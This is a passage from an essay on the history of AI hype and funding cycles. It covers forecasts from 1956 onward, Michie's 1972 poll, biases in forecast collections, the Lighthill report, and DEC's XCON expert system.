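People in earlier booms also had reasons to think theirs was different, which is the main difficulty for this view. At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran said that AI had undergone a "discontinuity" because researchers now understood how much depended on knowledge. He rejected the comparison with the failed work on machine translation, which he thought had rested on too few ideas. John McDermott said AI could already produce extremely helpful software. Ohlander listed new AI efforts in the Army, Navy and Air Force and growing interest among the intelligence agencies. He put the chances of another cut like the one to speech research at "nil". An employee of a very large company told the researchers that constant demand from business would "flatten your boom and bust cycle".

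People today cite technical breakthroughs, useful products, several funders and steady business demand as reasons the present boom is different. The same reasons were available about three years before the winter began, and so was a version of the argument from scale. Chandrasekaran complained at the time that some people thought they needed only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules or faster machines. These reasons therefore deserve little weight when someone states them only in general terms.

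In 1969 an optimist could have cited impressive programs, faster computers, generous military funding and even machines that learned from examples, called perceptrons. Newspapers had reported predictions that later perceptrons would translate speech instantly. But the optimist could not have cited a substantial market of paying customers.

By 1984 expert systems had some customers, but not many. When someone in the audience asked for examples in successful operation, John McDermott named several and said that one company, Digital Equipment, had five or six. He did not know how much money the others saved or how regularly people used them. Nobody could then have described a system that large numbers of people used for many different tasks without specialists writing new rules for each one. Nor did anyone have a scaling law that had held over a very wide range of computing power. The case that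 the present boom is different should rest on such systems and scaling laws, because the people who were wrong before had neither.

They are better evidence against an AI winter than against a market crash. Senator cites the internet as a boom that proved justified, although it too had growing pains after the hype of the late 1990s. Some investors who were right about the internet still overpaid for Cisco in 2000.

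Steadier funding hasn't made companies and their leaders more likely to keep their promises about AI on time, either. 虎嗅网 counted 239 public promises with a target year and found that about 10% had been kept on time. Of the 95 promises about self-driving cars, six had been kept.

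## The view that the history supports no firm rate

Both views so far assume that the history of AI holds a usable lesson but disagree about whether it applies to the present boom. On a third view, the record is too poor to support such a lesson. It contains few cases, people remember the boldest predictions best, and each boom promised something different. Someone who holds this view can agree that many AI forecasts failed but deny that the failures show how much to discount a claim made today.

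### Different booms, different promises

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, gathered much of the evidence for this view. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it should adjust its own expectations for errors in earlier forecasts. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He also tried to work out what he would have believed if he had been forecasting AI at the time.

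He concluded that people widely promised human-level AI only from about 1956 to 1973, and that the 1980s boom was mainly about narrow commercial programs. By the early to mid 1970s, most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was and to guard against optimistic predictions. The three individual forecasts of human-level AI that he found for 1971 to 1992 all extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it might match the brain, and had little to do with expert systems. In 1982 the AI researcher Patrick Winston told Fortune he was worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment, "as happened before".

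The difference between the two booms matters because a base rate has to come from repeated trials of the same thing. People now promise both human-level AI and profitable tools, so each promise has roughly one precedent, and one failure is very little evidence for estimating a rate.

Someone like Hanson could reply that people in each boom expected AI to soon change the economy far more than it did, so the booms are trials of one claim. But this broad description leaves out how much the shortfalls differed. The deadline Simon set in 1960 for machines capable of any human work passed more than four decades ago, while some expert systems did what their owners had bought them to do.

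Muehlhauser calls the evidence about the 1980s mixed. Japan's Fifth Generation project was a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the article that quoted Winston opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser thought that opening was just a hook, because the rest of the article was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. His account is one reader's judgment, and he wondered whether others would get the same impressions from the same books. He also didn't collect figures on funding, so his study provides evidence mostly about whether promises come true, and little about how often winters follow booms.

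If researchers learned caution after 1973, a fixed discount also penalizes later forecasters for an error they had already corrected. But their caution did not protect the field, because companies and investors expected too much despite the warnings from Winston and the 1984 panel.

### The doubters of the 1960s

The predictions people remember are a poor sample of what researchers expected, even in the years when hopes were highest. Minsky denied making the best-known forecast attributed to him, which Life magazine printed in 1970. Simon claimed that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but he then listed jobs in which people would keep an advantage. Most early publications on AI gave no forecast. Muehlhauser thinks most early researchers may have doubted that progress would be rapid but had less reason than the optimists to write about it.

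Some doubters did speak up. At a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static, but Pierce was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing computer could eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop but was only slightly more hopeful than Pierce. He suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer.

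Muehlhauser guesses that he might have been an optimist after fewer than 15 hours of study, but that after more than 40 he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique. He admits that hindsight makes these guesses uncertain. If he is right, the early failures are mainly a warning against relying on a few enthusiasts, and how much to discount a claim depends on who makes it.

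### The 1972 poll

A 1972 poll is the best evidence that not everyone was too optimistic. Michie (1973) reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, and one question was how long it would take to build computers with adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that he could only record opinions.

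The median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost every survey since had produced a shorter median, usually 30 to 40 years. By her count, the survey had 63 respondents, while the largest collection of predictions she knew of contained only 11 others from before 1980. She argued that if the survey and the famous predictions disagree, the famous predictions are the outliers.

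Grace also noted that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year mark then passed in 2022 without human-level AI, so nearly three fifths of the answers have now turned out to be too early, though nobody knows yet by how much. If human-level AI arrives by 2036, the median answer from 1972 will have been wrong by less than 15 years, which would justify only a small discount.

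The poll was crude. Respondents seem to have had only five options, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method and may not have run the poll himself. The respondents had also seen 16 years of slow progress since Dartmouth, so we can't infer from their answers what the field believed in 1960. Researchers may also have had reasons to make AI sound distant. Powell (2023) argues that some who said in 1972 that it was "too early" to speculate about AI's effects on society were being disingenuous. Still, the poll fits other statements from the time. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

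### The collection of 65 forecasts

Attempts to measure past optimism have mostly used one collection of published predictions, which two contractors assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It originally contained 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The research group AI Impacts explains in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that it cut the number to 65 by removing duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also removed several large surveys that the compilers had entered as single predictions, which gave dozens of respondents the same weight as one forecaster.

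The remaining forecasts come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70% of the collection. MIRI had ties to some of these people and had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from another network, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts.

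Early dates are also more likely than late ones to be included in such a collection. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a collector will record their forecasts, but the others have no reason to bring it up. Similarly, Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test (passing for a person in conversation) by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

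AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave later median dates, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate. Surveys do not remove every bias, since people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, as AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out. The gap between the statements and the surveys is the closest this literature comes to a measured discount, but it is a difference between two sets of opinions, and nobody can yet check either set against the true date.

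### Comparing old forecasts with new ones

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew a stronger conclusion from the original 95 forecasts. They reduced each forecast to a single date and counted the years between when the forecast was made and that date. The gap was 16 to 25 years for 21 of the 62 forecasts they labeled expert and 13 of the 33 they labeled non-expert. The 15 forecasts that had already failed had a similar distribution of gaps to the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasts could well suffer from the same errors.

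Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a column in their spreadsheet that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, rather than whether the forecaster was an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was an error.

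AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an invented example, simplified here, to explain a subtler problem with the comparison with failed forecasts. In each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts human-level AI in ten years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2005, three of the nine forecasts have failed: the ten-year forecasts from 1980 and 1990, and the 20-year forecast from 1980. None of the 30-year forecasts has failed, even though forecasters behaved the same way throughout. If people's habits never change, then, failed forecasts should tend to be shorter than forecasts overall. If the two look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, people's habits have probably changed, which undermines the inference from old errors to new ones.

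The record of failures is also one-sided. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its date can be shown wrong only if the date was too early. Some past forecasters may have set the date too late, but nobody can show that yet.

AI Impacts also found that forecasts from before and after 2000 were similar, which is unsurprising because most of them were made within 20 years of one another. But all six forecasts from before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If the early forecasters had been like the later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. So the people who published forecasts before 1980 were probably more optimistic. However, there were only six of them, and the much larger group in the 1972 poll was not more optimistic.

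When forecasters in different decades all expect a similar wait, AI Impacts treats this as only weak grounds for suspecting that they are ignoring the evidence, because sensible forecasters could also expect similar waits. For example, if the chance of a decisive breakthrough were the same every year, the expected wait would stay the same however long people had already waited.

### Choosing a reference class

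Even with better records of past forecasts, a forecaster would still have to decide which past cases to count. The present boom belongs to several classes of events, which lead to different forecasts.

| Reference class | Examples | Funding | Promised results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI booms | 1956 to 1973, the 1980s | One or two winters in two cases | Main promises unmet at the time |
| Computing technologies | Specialized AI computers, the internet | Some markets vanished, others crashed and recovered | Some products disappeared, others spread almost everywhere |
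| General purpose technologies | Steam, electricity | Investors can lose heavily, as in the railroads | Very large effects, often after decades |

On the usual count, both past AI booms were followed by winters, but only one was if Haigh is right about the 1970s. Two cases are compatible with a very wide range of true rates. Computing technologies provide more cases, but the rate depends on whether the forecaster includes products most people have forgotten. The class of general purpose technologies has almost no failures because economists usually give a technology that name after it has changed the economy, so a forecaster who puts AI in that class has already assumed much of the answer.

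No rule determines which reference class is right. The cases in a narrow class are more like the present one, but there are fewer of them, while a broad class mixes cases that differ in who paid and for what.

Loose use of the term "outside view" makes the problem harder to notice. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people apply the term to many kinds of reasoning and recommends using more precise terms instead. One is reference class forecasting, which requires a count of past cases. The remark that people have always over-hyped AI includes no count, so it is not yet a forecast of that kind.

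### Is a rough reference class better than none?

People who favor the outside view reply that forecasters never have a perfect reference class. Questions in forecasting tournaments also fit into several classes, yet base rates still help. A rough class is useful if it predicts better than the alternative, which is often an expert's confidence in the details of the case. Muehlhauser notes that later studies, such as Philip Tetlock's from 2005, showed that experts are relatively poor forecasters.

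This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the history altogether, but it does not justify a particular discount. Most tournament questions have answers within months or a few years, so forecasters can learn which reference classes work. AI booms come decades apart, so forecasters get little feedback on the classes they choose for them. Choosing a class is a matter of judgment, and Armstrong and Sotala list a lack of feedback among the conditions in which experts perform badly.

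A forecaster can instead try several classes and look for conclusions they share. All three in the table suggest that some investors in the present boom will lose a lot of money. They lead to different conclusions about whether AI as a whole will lose funding for years and how late the promised results will be.

Where the classes disagree, the history is a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it later. Armstrong and Sotala recommend "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any forecast of when AI will arrive. A wider range includes more early dates as well as more late ones, so widening a forecast is different from discounting it. Someone who expects human-level AI in about 2035 might take both 2029 and 2060 more seriously.

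## Promises and cutbacks, 1956 to 1980

The belief that people have always promised too much for AI comes mainly from the first AI boom. Several of its leaders put dates on their predictions, so anyone can now check them. Funders severely cut several kinds of AI research between 1966 and the mid-1970s, but historians disagree about whether the field as a whole shrank.

### The dated predictions

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon argued at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that computers could now start to solve "ill-structured" problems by judgment, as managers did. These are problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, for which nobody has a reliable method of calculation. Simon and Newell (1958) wrote the talk together and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Its examples included a program that found proofs of theorems, one that played fair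 checkers and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) points out that a computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, using far more powerful hardware than Simon had. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to determine when, if ever, they came true.

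The British mathematician I. J. Good expected more than Simon and revised his dates several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (about 13 to 30 years), provided that people built one within a century. He expected such a machine to design a better one, after which people would hand all the problems of science to machines. In 1962 he put the date at 1978 and the cost at roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

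Marvin Minsky's predictions were less precise. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Minsky was 33 at the time and lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Met in 1997 |
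| Computer proves an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Met by 2026 |
| Machines can do any human work | 1960 | 1980 | Not met |
| Machines take over science | 1962 | 1978 | Not met |
| AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | About the mid-1990s | Not met |
| Machine far cleverer than any person | 1970 | 1984 to 2004 | Not met |

None of these predictions came true on time, and the one about chess took four times as long as Simon had allowed. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that predictions about computer graphics, databases and scientific computing were also overly optimistic, but were eventually met and surpassed. So the early record gives more reason to distrust forecasts about AI than forecasts about computing in general.

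In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's machine that sorted images into two categories and adjusted its own connections after each mistake. According to The Conversation, a short item deep inside The New York Times reported the Navy's prediction that the perceptron would lead to machines that could move around, speak, see, write, make copies of themselves and even be aware that they existed. This was the most extravagant claim of the period, and it had no date. The Navy was paying for Rosenblatt's research, which gave it a reason to praise the results.

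Other people with military connections were more cautious. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, who soon after ran the computing office of the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, reported that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He wrote that this left about 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Most respondents to the 1972 survey also expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years.

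### Two famous quotations

Two of the quotations people most often use to show early overconfidence are weaker evidence than they look. One is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable within 20 years of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that it comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that workers specialize in what they do relatively best, even if someone else could do it better. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, for example when operating earth-moving equipment, and in some problem solving and face-to-face services. He thought people would be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organizations.

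Simon's statement was mild as a forecast about jobs, because comparative advantage would leave people with work even if machines could do everything. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, but the context gives less support for that reading. In the same year, by Haigh's account, Simon expected researchers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade". He was still badly wrong about what machines would be able to do.

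The other quotation comes from a 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The journalist, Brad Darrach, quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald". It described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said that nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach because the team was changing computers at the time.

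The Conversation still repeats this quotation as fact, but Darrach was clearly an unreliable reporter, and it should not count as a failed forecast. Minsky's denial does not show that he was a cautious forecaster, however, since he had published the 1967 prediction himself. He later said he had agreed with John McCarthy's joke that AI would take between four and 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing it dates from 1981.

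### Why the programs did not scale up

Early AI programs mostly worked by searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows very fast as the problem gets larger. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the applied mathematician James Lighthill called this "combinatorial explosion" a general cause of the field's disappointments.

Suppose a program has to find the one correct order in which to stack some blocks, and it can test a million orders per second.

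| Blocks | Possible orders | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Almost none |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 4 seconds |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |
| 20 | 2.4 quintillion | 77,000 years |

Faster hardware hardly helps, since a computer a thousand times faster would still need 77 years for 20 blocks. Someone who had seen the program handle ten blocks in four seconds might reasonably, but wrongly, have expected it to manage 20 after a few years of better machines.

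Researchers tried to limit the explosion of possibilities with heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring most of them. A chess program, for example, scored each position with a formula based on what good players knew, and looked only a few moves ahead. Lighthill observed that such programs worked when, and only when, their programmers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. A program called Dendral could infer the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data because its makers had studied that task in detail. Its rules did not work for anything else, so success in one subject did not bring general intelligence closer.

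McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that AI researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He admitted that "some people were briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems, and that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates because they believed their schemes could handle any problem. In the 1970s, mathematicians' new methods for measuring the difficulty of problems made the outlook worse by showing that many of AI's standard tasks, such as planning and game playing, were at least as hard as a class of problems called NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem in that class without a combinatorial explosion.

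The gap between small and realistic problems was easy to miss because the small ones made good demonstrations. Terry Winograd's program at MIT held a conversation in English about colored blocks on an imaginary table. It moved the blocks on instruction, answered questions about what it had done and asked for clarification when an order was ambiguous. Lighthill admired the work and devoted a postscript to it, because it had made some researchers optimistic again. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about a table top. Because there were so few objects, the program could use logical proof to work out what an ambiguous sentence meant, but this method would not work for conversation about the world at large.

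Robots had the same trouble. One robot, Shakey, could barely get down a straight corridor. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

### The early skeptics

Some people gave good reasons for doubt well before the money was cut. The fullest critique was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, where Simon and Newell had begun their work on AI. Dreyfus argued that people do not think by searching through lists of explicit alternatives. A strong chess player sees at once which part of the board matters before working through particular moves.

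Muehlhauser expected little from Dreyfus, a philosopher who had written a dissertation on Heidegger, but after reading his report he judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers responded to the report at the time, and those who did often misrepresented it. Dreyfus was partly to blame, because he tended to write that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. This distinction matters now because present AI also runs on digital computers.

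Claude Shannon made the distinction more carefully. In 1961 he pointed out that computers performed one small operation at a time and that a single wrong connection could ruin the result, whereas the brain did many things at once and tolerated a lot of damage. He had in mind a different type of computer, in which no single component would have a simple function and large groups of components would work together. This is a fair description of the neural networks behind present AI. But in 1963 he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks for a decade or two, because they had at most a few thousand cells and the brain had billions.

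The best skeptics of the 1960s objected to particular methods that today's systems do not depend on, so their success is weak evidence that today's skeptics are right.

### Machine translation and neural networks

In 1964 the US government made John Pierce of Bell Labs chairman of ALPAC, a committee of seven scientists assessing work on translation by computer. Pierce already had doubts about AI, which McCarthy and Minsky had failed to overcome in 1961. The committee included linguists and an AI researcher, Alan Perlis. In 1966 it reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one.

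According to the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, the government then canceled all its funding for translation projects. Other accounts describe a drastic reduction. The cut went further than the committee had advised. The committee had not asked for research to stop, and it recommended supporting better ways to evaluate translations, tools to speed up human translators and studies of how people used the results. The cut affected only one application of AI.

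Neural networks lost their funding a few years later. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved several limits on simple networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The best-known limit is that no choice of weights and threshold makes a single perceptron answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise.

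1. When both inputs are off, the total is zero and the answer must be "no", so the threshold cannot be below zero.
2. When only one input is on, the answer must be "yes", so each weight must exceed the threshold by itself.
3. When both are on, the total is the sum of two weights that each exceed the threshold, so the perceptron answers "yes" when it should answer "no".

An extra layer of connections solves the problem, but few researchers then knew how to train such networks. Russell and Norvig write that research funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing". The critics were also competitors, since Minsky's laboratory worked on programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Most leading AI researchers favored that approach, and it kept its funding.

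This episode shows that an idea can lose its funding and still prove useful later. Neural networks, which funders abandoned around 1970, led to today's large language models, while the approach funders preferred led to expert systems. Perceptrons disappointed people who believed the publicity of 1958, but those who concluded that neural networks would never be useful made the larger mistake.

### The Lighthill report

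Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill for his report in 1971. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the AI group at the University of Edinburgh, which was quarreling internally, was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics who knew little about AI, and he described the report as a layman's personal view after two months of reading and correspondence. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, records that he billed the council for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

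Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had hoped. Category B, which he called "building robots", was meant to connect the two. It covered general-purpose programs and machines that imitated human abilities without doing any useful job, and he judged it a failure. He expected A and C to separate over the next 25 years and join the fields that used them, so AI would stop being a single subject.

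He compared AI with ordinary engineering, which AI researchers seldom did. A British company had used conventional methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had satisfied the regulator that the system would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy thought the comparison unfair because the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway. He wrote that a machine would need AI to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it, though AI was not nearly ready for problems that hard.

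The main dispute was about category B. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose reply the council published with the report, said that B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behavior. McCarthy agreed that Lighthill had left out the main scientific purpose of AI. But he accused his own field of "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers publish that they have made a computer do something new without explaining how the program works, and he rated AI's success so far as only moderate. The two sides agreed more about what AI had achieved than about whether basic research in it deserved money.

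Historians also disagree about how independent the report was. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. In Agar's milder account, the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer", and his criticisms followed from his lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. On either account, the report was partly a product of local conflict, so it is poor evidence that inflated promises generally lead to cuts, although Lighthill did cite scientists who in 1972 were still predicting machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

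Accounts of the report's effect in Britain conflict. Bundy, who had joined Edinburgh in 1971, recalls in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI funding fell drastically in Britain and around the world. Russell and Norvig say the government ended support in all but two universities. *The Early Days of the AISB* (Alonso, 2024), which draws on the papers of Britain's AI society, finds that the winter was "rather mild". The council set up a standing AI panel in 1974 and kept awarding grants to Edinburgh staff, including Michie. Edinburgh and Sussex started AI courses in 1974 and 1975, and the society held its first conference and gained members steadily.

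Both accounts may be right. Courses and a few grants could have continued while money for large robotics projects disappeared. Britain did not start another major AI program until after 1982. Neither Bundy nor Alonso gives yearly amounts, so the size of the British cut is uncertain.

### Military money in the United States

American AI depended mainly on one funder, ARPA. By Haigh's account, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. It chose groups it knew, without formal competition, and did not require them to deliver anything specific. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress came to think that the military had too much power over university research, and they restricted military research money to work with a direct military purpose. This restriction ended ARPA's generosity and had little to do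 with broken promises about AI.

Haigh dates this law to 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, but other accounts put it earlier. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* identifies Senator Mike Mansfield's measure as section 203 of Public Law 91-121, which Congress passed in 1969. If so, the restriction came several years before the date usually given for the start of the winter, and its effect depended on how strictly officials applied it. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, became stricter in the mid-1970s under its director George Heilmeier. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes his tenure as the first prominent period in which the agency took a narrower view of what was useful to the armed services.

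The law applied to all kinds of research, so it would have reduced the freedom of AI laboratories even if AI had kept its promises. But the broken promises still mattered, because a field with profitable products could have turned to other funders, and early AI had few such products.

### Whether the 1970s were an AI winter

People usually describe these events as one winter, from 1974 to 1980. Haigh tested this account against the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART's membership about doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in Google's collection of English-language books through the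 1970s. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, during what people usually call AI's golden age.

These figures are strong evidence of interest in AI but much weaker evidence of funding. A student or a programmer in another field could join SIGART for a small fee without receiving a grant, so membership can rise while more people compete for less funding. An issue of the group's bulletin divided American AI into a few prominent sites with major efforts, many smaller ones, and a scattering of interested people in other fields. DARPA's cuts would have fallen mainly on the prominent sites, while most of the new members may have belonged to the other two groups.

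The same division may explain why the story of an AI winter became so popular. Researchers at the prominent sites lost the most, and Haigh points out that they were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, similarly notes that most histories of AI come from insiders, usually with a narrowly American perspective.

Nils Nilsson, the insider who saw "boomtimes" from about 1975, contradicts the usual story about funding. He wrote that the law on military research and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but that the promise of important applications "sustained overall funding levels from both government and industry". This is the most direct testimony, but the passage gives no amounts. A budget that stayed level in dollars from 1973 to 1980 would have lost over 40% of its value to inflation, because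 American consumer prices rose by more than 80%.

Interest in AI rose in the 1970s, so the decade was not an AI winter, although total funding may have fallen. It is more accurate to speak of separate busts in machine translation, neural networks, speech recognition and British robotics. The National Academies confirm that most federal support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, so the best way to find out whether funding fell would be to reconstruct DARPA's yearly spending on AI in the 1970s and adjust it for inflation. Neither Haigh nor Muehlhauser attempted this.

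## The rise and collapse of expert systems

Nobody disputes that an AI winter followed the expert systems boom, so that boom is the best case for studying how an AI boom fails and which parts of it survive.

### How an expert system works

An expert system combines if-then rules with a general program called an inference engine. The engine compares the rules with the facts of a case and carries out a rule whose conditions are met. The result becomes a new fact, which may meet the conditions of another rule.

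Suppose a computer maker wants to check its customers' orders and writes these four rules, invented here as an example:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add an expansion cabinet.
4. If an expansion cabinet has no cable to the main cabinet, add a cable.

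A customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose only cabinet is already full.

| Step | Facts that match a rule | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A disk drive has no controller | Adds a controller |
| 2 | The controller has no slot, and the cabinet is full | Adds an expansion cabinet |
| 3 | The controller has no slot, and the new cabinet has space | Puts the controller in the new cabinet |
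| 4 | The new cabinet has no cable | Adds a cable |

No more rules apply, so the program stops. The customer needed a cable because of the disk drive, although no single rule connects the two.

Some expert systems reason backward. Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, started from a possible conclusion and looked for facts that would support it. Its inference engine contained no medical knowledge, so researchers at Stanford University could remove the medical rules and reuse the rest for other subjects. Companies later sold empty systems of this kind, called shells, for customers to fill with their own rules.

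### XCON at Digital Equipment

The most famous expert system did a much larger version of the task in the example. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers combine components freely, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Technical editors checked every order for missing or incompatible parts, which held up production. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs.

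John McDermott began work on the problem in December 1978. His first version had about 250 rules and took three months of one person's time, as McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years*. It handled simple orders correctly. He guessed it had about half the knowledge it needed, but the number of rules tripled in the next five months because unusual orders needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

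XCON, DEC's name for the program McDermott called R1, had 772 rules, of which 480 were about configuring computers (McDermott, *R1*, 1980). Histories often give 480 as the total for the first release. In late 1979 six specialists checked the program's work on 50 real orders, usually spending an hour or more on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, it configured all 50 orders correctly. That is weak evidence about how it would handle new orders, but by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

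DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University gives a lower figure of $25 million for XCON. Either amount would have impressed other companies, but the task suited the method unusually well. McDermott almost started with an older line of DEC computers that had more than ten times as many components, and he thought DEC would probably never have adopted the program if he had.

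XCON needed constant work because DEC kept changing its products.

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 |
| September 1979 | About 750 |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Stephen Polit of DEC thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. He recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of XCON's rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. The program still worked well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC developed a new programming language for XCON's successor.

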